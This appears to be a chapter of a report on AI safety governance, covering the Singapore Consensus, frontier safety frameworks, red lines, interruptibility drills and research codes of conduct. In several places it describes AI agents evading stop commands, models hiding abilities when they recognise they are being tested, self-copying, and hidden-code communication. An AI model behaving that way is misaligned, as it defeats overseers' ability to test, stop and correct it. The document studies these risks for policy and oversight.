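A planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft of the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies, governments and universities. More than 100 people discussed the draft at the first meeting, in April 2025, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments. They describe the result as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus" and mention no vote. The procedure therefore seems closest to the IETF's, with the writers judging when they had dealt with the objections.

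The writers also avoided a dispute over terms such as "alignment" and "control", which researchers define in incompatible ways. They included a glossary of how they used each term and did not claim that their definitions were better than others.

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singaporean officials described the text as a living document, and scientists revised it after their second meeting, in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute credits more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Contributors to the first edition included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but nobody from China's largest technology companies. People from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined for the second.

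The 2025 edition sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth, societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. They had previously treated it as a small part of control, but made it a separate area because incidents of misuse were increasing despite efforts to prevent them. They estimated that the best models with downloadable weights are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, and users can remove the safeguards from downloadable models. The new area includes research on patching vulnerable software faster, reporting incidents and identifying AI agents online.

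Many of the priorities are far more specific than anything in the 2017 principles. The contributors want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that retraining cannot easily restore it. They also want studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker with biological weapons. They acknowledge that not all of them would rank the priorities the same way.

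### Why rivals agree on research and not on limits

The contributors call much of this research an "area of mutual interest", and compare it to the way Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for customers. They take the idea from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which looks at why rival states have cooperated on sensitive technology. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental explosion would have endangered both countries, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

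An example with invented numbers shows why limits on releasing models are harder to agree on than safety studies. Suppose a safety study costs a company 1 unit and is worth 3 units to the company and 3 to its rival, which can read the results. The company gains $3 - 1 = 2$ whatever its rival does. Now suppose that delaying a model costs the company 4 units in lost sales and reduces a shared danger by an amount worth 3 to each company. The delay changes the company's own position by $3 - 4 = -1$, whatever its rival does. If both delay, each gains $3 + 3 - 4 = 2$. Both would therefore be better off delaying together, but neither has a reason to do so unless it can check on the other.

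Bucknall and colleagues warn that some safety research can also make models more capable, as happened with training on people's ratings of a model's answers. Testing for knowledge about weapons can expose state secrets, and a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues think verification methods and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation. Research on verification could eventually make a joint delay possible by letting each side check what the other was doing.

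The Singapore Consensus also calls for a fairly weak kind of cooperation, which Bucknall and colleagues call coordination. Each party pursues a common goal separately, whereas in collaboration they work on it together. A Chinese laboratory and an American one can both follow the list of priorities without exchanging files.

Individual scientists from the two countries can agree on limits, as the IDAIS participants did in London. The Singapore text doesn't demand delayed releases, although the founders of IDAIS helped to steer it. Company staff and government officials also contributed, and the organisers had ruled out policy. The text comes closest to such a demand when it lists "red lines" and thresholds for unacceptable risk as research subjects, but a company can help to work out where a threshold should lie without promising to stop there.

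The contributors write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but that market incentives were too weak to make companies act. They do not claim that more research would be enough.

### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 meeting went beyond research priorities only in a companion report, where the contributors set out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human help.

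| Principle | What developers and operators should do |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give an agent only the access that its task requires |
| Traceable identity | Make clear which agent acted and on whose authority |
| Auditability | Keep records of its actions that nobody can alter unnoticed |
| Validated deployment | Test it for the intended use and release it in stages |
| Adversarial resilience | Test it against deliberate attacks, including attacks through its tools |
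| Multi-agent stability | Stop errors from spreading between agents |
| Runtime assurance | Detect and contain unusual behaviour while it works |
| Interruptibility | Keep a way to stop it that it cannot disable |
| Legibility | Make its plans and choices understandable to people |
| Human oversight | Have a person review high-stakes or irreversible actions |

These principles are drawn from practices that several companies and governments had already adopted or recommended independently. The principle of human oversight, for example, draws on the EU's AI Act, guidance from Singapore, and products from OpenAI and Amazon that pause for a user's approval before certain actions. This kind of agreement is more convincing than a vote because some of the companies have already spent money on the practices. But it tends to favour practices that companies were willing to adopt anyway.

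Companies can also adopt the same principle, such as human oversight, without knowing how to make it work. Anthropic and Perplexity told the US government that users who see many requests for approval start to grant them without looking. The product would still have a human in the loop, but that person would no longer check much. Each principle therefore needs a test for whether a laboratory follows it.

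The ten principles address agents that are malfunctioning or that someone has misused or compromised, but they omit what may be the hardest problem, agents that work as their developers built them and effectively pursue the wrong goals. The contributors call their findings exploratory and consider the principles for multi-agent systems the least mature.

### Agreement across countries

Long before the Singapore meetings, governments, companies and researchers had published dozens of AI ethics guidelines with similar contents. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 of them in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The United States and Britain had produced more than a third of the documents, so the count is weak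 evidence of what people in Africa or South America thought. Jobin and her colleagues also found that the guidelines differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice.

A more inclusive text followed in November 2021, when all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The United States was not a member at the time. The members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. They included China, which has one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras. The Recommendation is not binding, and each government can decide what counts as mass surveillance.

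Siddiqui and colleagues have since made a closer comparison of 44 American and Chinese texts, collected in April 2024. They found at least moderate overlap in every major category of risk except privacy. Two of the researchers graded the overlap in each category independently and settled their differences by discussion. The team did not measure how consistently it had classified the underlying passages, so the grades are informed judgements.

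Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, reached a gloomier conclusion by examining which words appear near "safety" in official texts from the EU, the United States and China. They scored pairs of words by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\text{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares of 15-word passages that contain each word, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contains both. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they never appear apart. If two words each appeared in 10 per cent of passages and together in 4 per cent, the score would be $\ln 4/\ln 25 \approx 0.43$.

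The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU's texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American texts (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the word most closely associated with *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang infer that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise and China as part of society's infrastructure. They conclude that the three use the same term but are governing different things.

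Their numbers support a weaker claim. "Health and safety" is a stock phrase in European law, which may explain much of the EU's score, and *anquan* would appear near different words than "safety" does even if the policies were identical. The texts also differ in kind, ranging from a statute to a diplomatic initiative. Still, an American official who hears a Chinese colleague endorse "AI safety" would be wise to ask whether the term includes controlling what a chatbot tells people about politics.

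Agreement is clearer when people name a particular danger or action. GCSP finds that the major powers now all worry about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It also finds broad support for testing frontier models before release. But the United States and the EU disagree on whether governments may require such testing. An American executive order of June 2026 makes it voluntary, with up to 30 days of government access, and rejects compulsory licensing, whereas the EU places legal duties on developers of the most capable models.

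Laboratories may also endorse practices they do not follow. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese ones acknowledge the practice but have not systematically adopted it. That comparison relies on documents that Siddiqui and colleagues collected in 2024, and some Chinese institutions have since changed their practices. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, now runs evaluations much like the American ones.

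### Can a vague agreement guide action?

Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford made the best-known case against relying on shared principles in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He argued that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" let people with deep political and moral disagreements sign the same document, and that the disagreements return as soon as someone has to make a decision. Medicine also relies on broad principles, but in his view doctors have four things that AI developers lacked: a shared aim (helping the patient), a long professional tradition, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that hold them to account.

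Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, offer a partial defence. They wanted researchers who worry about AI's present harms to cooperate with those who worry about its long-term dangers, and borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people with different moral theories still agree on what to do. As *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises their argument, such an agreement makes sense when the available information cannot resolve the theoretical disagreement and both sides want to address the same urgent practical problems.

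The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea in the 1990s, distinguished two situations. People may agree on a particular decision but not on the reasons for it, or they may agree on a general principle but not on what it requires in particular cases. Testing models before release can be an example of the first, since someone who fears terrorists and someone who fears runaway AI can both want the same test. Mittelstadt's objection has little force there, but much more against the principle that Weld and Yampolskiy both supported, which would not have told either of them what to do.

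A general principle can still be useful as a standard for criticism. One of the Asilomar principles holds that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". The Future of Life Institute quoted this principle in March 2023, when it called for a pause in training the most powerful models. As Blue and Hogan recount, the institute complained that nobody was planning at that level. But a company could reply that it was already taking enough care, and the principle provided no way to settle the argument.

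A vague agreement can decide such cases only if someone has the authority to fill in the details. Courts do this for constitutions, and the NIH committee did it for the 1975 Asilomar statement. The participants in the 2017 conference gave nobody that job, so each company could interpret the principles for itself.

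## Turning a principle into a safety norm that can be tested

Turning a principle into a testable norm requires specifying seven things: the hazard, who must comply, what triggers the duty, what to measure, what action a bad result requires, what evidence to disclose and the date of review. A gap in any of these lets people comply only on paper. If a norm doesn't specify who must comply, the developer of a model and the business that uses it can each assume that the other is responsible. If it doesn't require action after a bad result, a company can run the test, fail it and release the model anyway.

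### Interruptibility, step by step

Interruptibility is one of the ten principles for AI agents from the 2026 Singapore meeting. The Singapore AI Safety Institute defines it as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, by means the agent cannot tamper with. Developers should build the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, and the businesses that deploy the agent should decide when to use it. Whoever controls the system the agent runs on should undo any damage.

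This is more specific than most principles, but it has no time limit, pass mark or consequence for failing. The table adds all three, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

| Step | Choice for interruptibility |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent goes on doing harm after a person has tried to stop it |
| Actor | The company that runs the agent, which names one senior employee as responsible |
| Trigger | The company is about to launch or update an agent that can spend money, send messages or change files without approval |
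| Measurement | An independent team gives the stop command at a random moment in each of 300 ordinary tasks and times how long the agent takes to halt |
| Required action | If any stop takes more than 10 seconds, the company keeps the agent offline until it has fixed the fault and passed 300 new drills |
| Evidence | The date and result of every series of drills, including failed ones |
| Review | After six months, or sooner if an agent anywhere evades a stop command |

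A version that nobody can check might read:

> Operators should be able to interrupt AI agents safely and effectively at any time.

A version that an outsider could check, given access to the results, might read:

> Before launching or updating an agent that can act without approval, the company that runs it will have an independent team stop it at random moments in 300 tasks. If the agent, or any agent it has started, takes more than 10 seconds to halt, the company will keep it offline until it has fixed the fault and passed 300 new drills. A named senior employee will publish the results of every series of drills. The company will review this norm after six months.

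Running more drills makes rare failures easier to detect. An agent that ignored the stop command 1 per cent of the time would get through 30 drills without a failure about 74 per cent of the time ($0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$), but through 300 drills only about 5 per cent of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). Without the duty to publish failed series, a company could repeat the 300 drills up to 20 times, fix nothing, and publish only the series it passed. It would have about a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once.

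Similarly, McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that a checkable answer about who controls an AI system needs a named person, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. He also wants the person in control to have something to lose by failing to act, which is a good reason to name an individual as well as a company.

The norm covers less than the principle did because it has to be precise enough to test. An agent could halt within 10 seconds and still leave a payment half made. The drills do not test whether anyone can reverse what the agent has done, which would need a second norm. A sudden halt may also be the wrong response to a small problem, so IBM researchers have proposed a "containment ladder", in which operators first slow the agent down, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and shut it down only in critical cases.

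Human oversight is harder to turn into a testable norm. Under Singapore's guidance, a person should approve an agent's action when the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the behaviour is unusual or the user has set a limit. But nobody can tell from a log of approvals whether the person was paying attention. Testers could measure this by mixing fake requests for dangerous actions in with the real ones and counting how many of the fakes the reviewer refuses. Airports check baggage screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

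### Four forms of norm

The same concern can lead to norms of very different strength. The weakest is a recommended practice, such as advice to put the stop mechanism where the agent cannot reach it. The people who recommend it need some evidence that it helps, but they need not measure how well any particular company carries it out.

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information, such as its drill results, but sets no pass mark. It works only if companies use the same test method, because a company that tests its agents on easy tasks will report better figures than one that uses hard tasks.

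An if-then commitment adds a threshold and a response to a principle. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place or stop. The company has to measure both the danger and the strength of the safeguards before anyone comes to harm.

A red line allows no exceptions. A red line on interruptibility would prohibit anyone from building an agent that can disable its own stop mechanism. This kind of norm is the hardest to test, because a developer has to show that an ability is absent.

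When scientists cannot yet measure a danger well, they may do better to start by asking companies to publish their test results. Those results would help scientists choose a sensible threshold later. If they set a red line that nobody can test, each company will decide whether it has crossed that line.

### If-then commitments in frontier safety frameworks

Companies make most of their if-then commitments in frontier safety frameworks, where they set out which severe risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading AI companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Twelve of them had published frameworks by December 2025, when SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, compared those frameworks.

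*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a commitment should work. The company first sets a limit on the risk it will accept, based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards, and explains why meeting the standard would keep the risk within the limit. If it cannot meet the standard, it pauses.

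Suppose a company will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a particular catastrophe, and estimates that releasing a model without safeguards would raise the chance to 1 in 500. Its safeguards must then remove at least 95 per cent of the risk, because $\frac{1}{500} \times 0.05 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$. Outsiders would know what the company had promised, and could dispute its estimate or test its safeguards.

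None of the twelve companies has gone that far. xAI and OpenAI defined a catastrophe but did not give a probability of one that they would accept. xAI defined it as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI defined it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The thresholds for dangerous abilities are sometimes more exact. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI is an improvement comparable to that from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker would be meaningful. The requirements for safeguards are even vaguer. No company promised, for example, that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards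 would succeed.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and her colleagues graded each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria, which they took from an earlier proposal for adapting risk management from fields such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked the results for consistency. They graded only what the companies had written, not what the companies did, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

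Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The table's last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice adopted by any of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
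| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Identifying risks has the lowest median, largely because no company had a real process for finding unknown dangers. But Stelling and colleagues consider risk analysis the weakest area, since even the combined best practices reach only 39 per cent. They suggest that companies could improve their governance by borrowing from banks or airlines, whereas some methods needed to analyse AI risks may not exist yet. Safeguards against loss of control also scored low, with a median of 6 per cent.

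The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard that SaferAI's own researchers helped to write. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent for their broader safety work, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The ranking is therefore less informative than the passages the researchers quote from the frameworks, which anyone can look up.

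### Why outsiders often cannot tell whether a company kept its word

Much of the difficulty in testing companies' safety commitments comes from their wording. If a company writes that it "may consider" a pause, it keeps its word whether it pauses or not. Several companies also promise to develop safeguards later, so nobody can yet judge whether they will be adequate. Executives usually make the final decision, and at OpenAI they can accept whatever risk remains.

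Some commitments depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so a rival's equally dangerous model could stop the threshold from applying. Companies have a reason to include such clauses if they fear losing business by holding back alone. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to do the same.

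Companies can also rewrite a threshold. Google DeepMind's second framework referred to AI that would speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The third refers only to "historical rates", which outsiders would find much harder to check. Stelling and her colleagues accept that a company may have learned something that justifies such a change, but outsiders can't tell whether it has unless the company explains. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it published its reasons.

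The researchers conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies to learn from than as promises to the public. A company still working out how to manage a new risk has good reason to keep its commitments flexible, but that flexibility makes it hard for others to enforce the framework as a safety norm. Some legislators have already begun to use frameworks as enforceable norms.

More recent commitments share some of these strengths and weaknesses. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026, Anthropic introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the AI frontier, during which it will not use the model for research to make later models more capable. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could check whether it waited 14 days, but deciding whether a model advances the frontier requires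 judgment. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each new threshold, but there is no agreed scale for defining those thresholds.

### Red lines and the 2026 deadline

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations now support the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began in September 2025. Its organisers do not endorse particular red lines, but they give examples of bans on how people use AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, and on what AI can do, such as copying itself without permission.

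OpenAI has promised that if a model reaches a critical level of skill in cyberattacks, the company will halt its development until it has specified good enough safeguards. The organisers cite this promise to argue that companies have already started putting red lines into practice. But it is an if-then commitment, because a red line would hold however good the safeguards were.

In December 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit that helps to run the campaign, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries for a closed discussion at the Athens Roundtable, held in London that year. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups the experts' proposals into seven domains. The right-hand column below adds a question that anyone writing a norm would have to answer about each proposal.

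| Domain | A red line that participants discussed | What somebody would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | No systems with superhuman powers of persuasion | How to compare a system with the most persuasive people |
| Loss of control | No systems that update their own weights as they run | Whether this includes minor updates from ordinary use |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No answers that help people to develop them | How much help is too much |
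| Cyberattacks | No models able to communicate in hidden codes | How to find a code that is meant to escape notice |
| Critical infrastructure | No AI control of power or water systems without human intervention | Whether the person really makes the decision |
| Autonomous weapons and escalation | No AI able to launch nuclear weapons by itself | How to inspect secret command systems |
| Human rights and justice | No AI decisions on criminal sentences | Whether judges simply adopt what the software recommends |

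The proposals had notable support at the meeting but not full consensus. Six domains much like these came up at every workshop the campaign's organisers held, which they see as a sign of convergence. This evidence is limited because the same campaign convened the workshops, and because people who agree that cyberattacks are a worry may still disagree about which model to ban.

By early December, governments had not reached the enforceable international agreement that the signatories wanted by the end of 2026. In their own timetable, the organisers envisaged a more modest step by the end of the year, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them.

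The closest thing to a result was the declaration on keeping AI under human control, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed it on 21 September. It asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. It did not specify any thresholds, and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Even if UN members created the institution as described, states would meet when a model crossed a threshold but would not necessarily ban it.

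The next day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, and describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. In November, António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). A framework completed by his deadline would come about a year after the date the campaign set for enforceable red lines.

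In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, argued that groups of countries could act first, at least on children's safety, rather than wait for all 193 member states (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). This would bypass American opposition, but most frontier models come from the United States and China, so a red line without those two countries would mainly restrict what companies could sell elsewhere.

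The United States and China have agreed on at least one limit on AI. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government wanted AI to make that decision, and the agreement didn't require any civilian company to give up a product. Neither country can easily check whether the other is complying.

### Checking that a model lacks an ability

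The campaign's organisers cite arms control as proof that countries can agree on bans. The record of arms control also shows that a ban's success depends heavily on what inspectors can count. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

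An AI model's abilities are harder to inspect than a stockpile. A tester can prove that a model is able to do something forbidden by getting it to do so, but if the tester fails, somebody else may still succeed with a different prompt, better tools or further training. The arithmetic behind the 300 stop drills does not help much here, because the drills sample ordinary tasks at random, while an attacker looks for the one request that works. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, 10,000 random tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing it, and once an attacker has found it, everybody can use it.

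Many abilities also develop gradually. Participants at the Athens meeting noted that AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement will look arbitrary, and companies close to the limit will contest it. A regulator can still set a limit, as governments do with speed limits, but it needs a measurement that gives roughly the same result each time.

An if-then commitment can also fail unnoticed when a model recognises that it is being tested, a problem Bengio warned governments about in Geneva in July (dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*). If the model hides an ability, its test results stay below the threshold that would trigger the commitment. A low score on a test of dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, though a high score is still good evidence of danger.

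Norm-writers can allow for this by setting thresholds well below the level they fear and by requiring companies to monitor models after release. They can also choose norms that depend less on how the model behaves in a test. In the interruptibility example, a team could run unannounced drills on agents already at work, and the stop command could cut off the agent's computer instead of instructing the agent to halt.

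*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether the company ran a test, waited 14 days or restricted an agent's internet access, even if nobody knew for certain what the model could do. But a company could follow every required step and still release a dangerous model.

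## Getting researchers and laboratories to follow the norm

Researchers and companies may ignore even a norm that anyone could test. Scientists usually start by publishing the norm, often as a code of conduct, and hope that colleagues who read it will behave differently. Experiments on codes and oaths suggest that this sometimes works, but much depends on what the text says and when people see it.

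### Does reading a code change decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects such decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a new company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The control group read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

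The participants then responded to 11 short written dilemmas, based mostly on questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. One dilemma was whether to copy the company's source code to a personal drive to finish work at home or stay late at the office. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for either students or professionals.

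Because chance decided who saw the code, the experiment is good evidence against a large effect. It could easily have missed a moderate one. There were 49 professionals in the code group and 56 in the control group, so if opinion on a vignette was evenly split, the standard error of the difference between the groups was about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{49}+\frac{0.25}{56}} \approx 0.098$$

The groups therefore had to differ by about 19 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant, and by more after the researchers corrected for 11 comparisons. On the vignette about responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59 per cent of the controls, a difference that could be real or due to chance.

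The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the ACM code adds to a general reminder. Participants reported what they would do, with nothing at stake. They also faced no penalty for breaking the code, so the result doesn't show what happens when an employer or professional society enforces a code.

Research in other fields is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. These studies also relied on simulated decisions.

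A later experiment in the Netherlands measured real behaviour. Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in the financial sector to take an oath that includes a promise to put customers' interests at the centre. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors posing as customers to 201 bank branches. The auditors said they wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car, although they had €12,000 in savings and would have done better to use that money. Without a reminder of the oath, 46.3 per cent of advisers favoured the loan. When the auditor first asked what the oath was for, 29.9 per cent did. Asking how the bank protected its customers, without mentioning the oath, had no such effect.

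If the three groups were the same size, the reminder changed the advice of about 11 people out of 67, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. All the advisers had taken the oath, so the experiment tested only the reminder. Bankers are also personally accountable for keeping this oath, whereas participants in the ACM study had only read the code.

The wording of an oath matters too. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who could earn more in an online game by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the oaths significantly improved honesty, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. According to IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, the most effective oath named the exact behaviour, reporting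 one's final income correctly, while appeals to morality or social responsibility did little.

This is another reason to turn principles into specific norms. Suppose a developer has to sign a statement, just before releasing an agent, that an independent team ran 300 stop drills. That developer is probably more likely to follow the norm than one who once endorsed human oversight. But many decisions about AI lack the obvious right answer that the tax game had.

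### Conference rules

Researchers can ignore a code, but most academics need to publish, which gives conferences some leverage over them. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the possible consequences of their work for society, both good and bad. Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the advisers received 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statement or removed problematic data. The conference had more than 9,000 submissions that year, according to *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), so the advisers saw about one in 700.

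In 2021 the organisers replaced the essay with a checklist, and that year they rejected one paper on ethical grounds (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, 2026). NeurIPS still requires the checklist but no separate section on broader impacts (NeurIPS, 2026). Under its code of ethics, authors should release models that carry a high risk of misuse only with the necessary safeguards. Penalties can include withdrawal of a published paper and a report to the author's employer. However, ethics reviewers only advise the main committee, which in rare cases rejects papers for gross violations (NeurIPS, call for ethics reviewers, 2026).

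A checklist is easy to fill in without much thought. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined the checklists for 3,214 papers accepted in 2025 by EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. In the main track, 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Of the explanations for answering "no", 44.9 per cent were empty, too brief or otherwise poor. About 6 per cent of checklists contradicted themselves.

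Some of those authors may have had little to discuss. In interviews for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of security and privacy conferences, six researchers pointed out that some work, such as certain studies in cryptography, does not need an in-depth ethics section. Interviewees also thought that writing these sections helped junior researchers plan later studies, a benefit that counting ticked boxes would not measure.

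Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the research itself. They took papers that reviewers at ICLR, another major AI conference, had flagged for ethical concerns and that were rejected or withdrawn. They found later public versions of 446 of these papers and compared them with the original submissions.

| What changed after the ethics flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
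| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17 per cent of the authors had changed what they did, for example by removing names from a dataset or adding a safety test. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. By then they had usually collected their data and run their experiments. The next conference's reviewers might never hear of the concern.

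The 17 per cent estimate could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the researchers could not count projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag, and they left out accepted papers, whose authors may have changed more to get in. Some flags were probably mistaken, too. But the 76 changes may also have had other causes, which would make the estimate too high. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, and they want conferences to review a project's ethics before the experiments begin.

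### Funders and journals

Funders already see projects at an early stage. In 2020 Stanford University began requiring researchers in an AI grant programme to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they received their money. The researchers described their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them, and a panel from several disciplines responded. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues reported on the first 41 proposals in a 2021 article. Of the researchers they surveyed and interviewed, 58 per cent thought the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

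That 58 per cent is not comparable with the 17 per cent at ICLR, because the Stanford researchers were judging their own behaviour and nobody checked their projects against similar ones that had skipped the review. Still, a plan is easier to change than a finished experiment. The panel mainly gave advice, whereas the NIH attached fixed safety rules to its recombinant DNA grants.

Medical journals have shown that editors can influence companies. In 2004 a group of leading journals announced that they would stop publishing clinical trials that were not in a public register, which made it harder for drug companies to hide trials with disappointing results. Deborah Zarin and colleagues found that the number of trials on the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005, as the registration deadline passed. No law required most of those registrations, but drug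 companies wanted their results in these journals because doctors read them.

The editors were less careful about checking registration. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that researchers had adequately registered fewer than half of 323 published trials. By then, Congress had made registration compulsory for many trials.

AI companies depend much less on journals, since they can announce a model on their own website and sell it the same day. Journals may also make exceptions for famous results. *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, but in May 2024 it published a paper without code on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. More than a thousand scientists signed a protest letter, and the company released the code for academic use that November. The protesters were defending openness, which can conflict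 with safety. Some biologists now want to withhold certain pathogen data for that reason.
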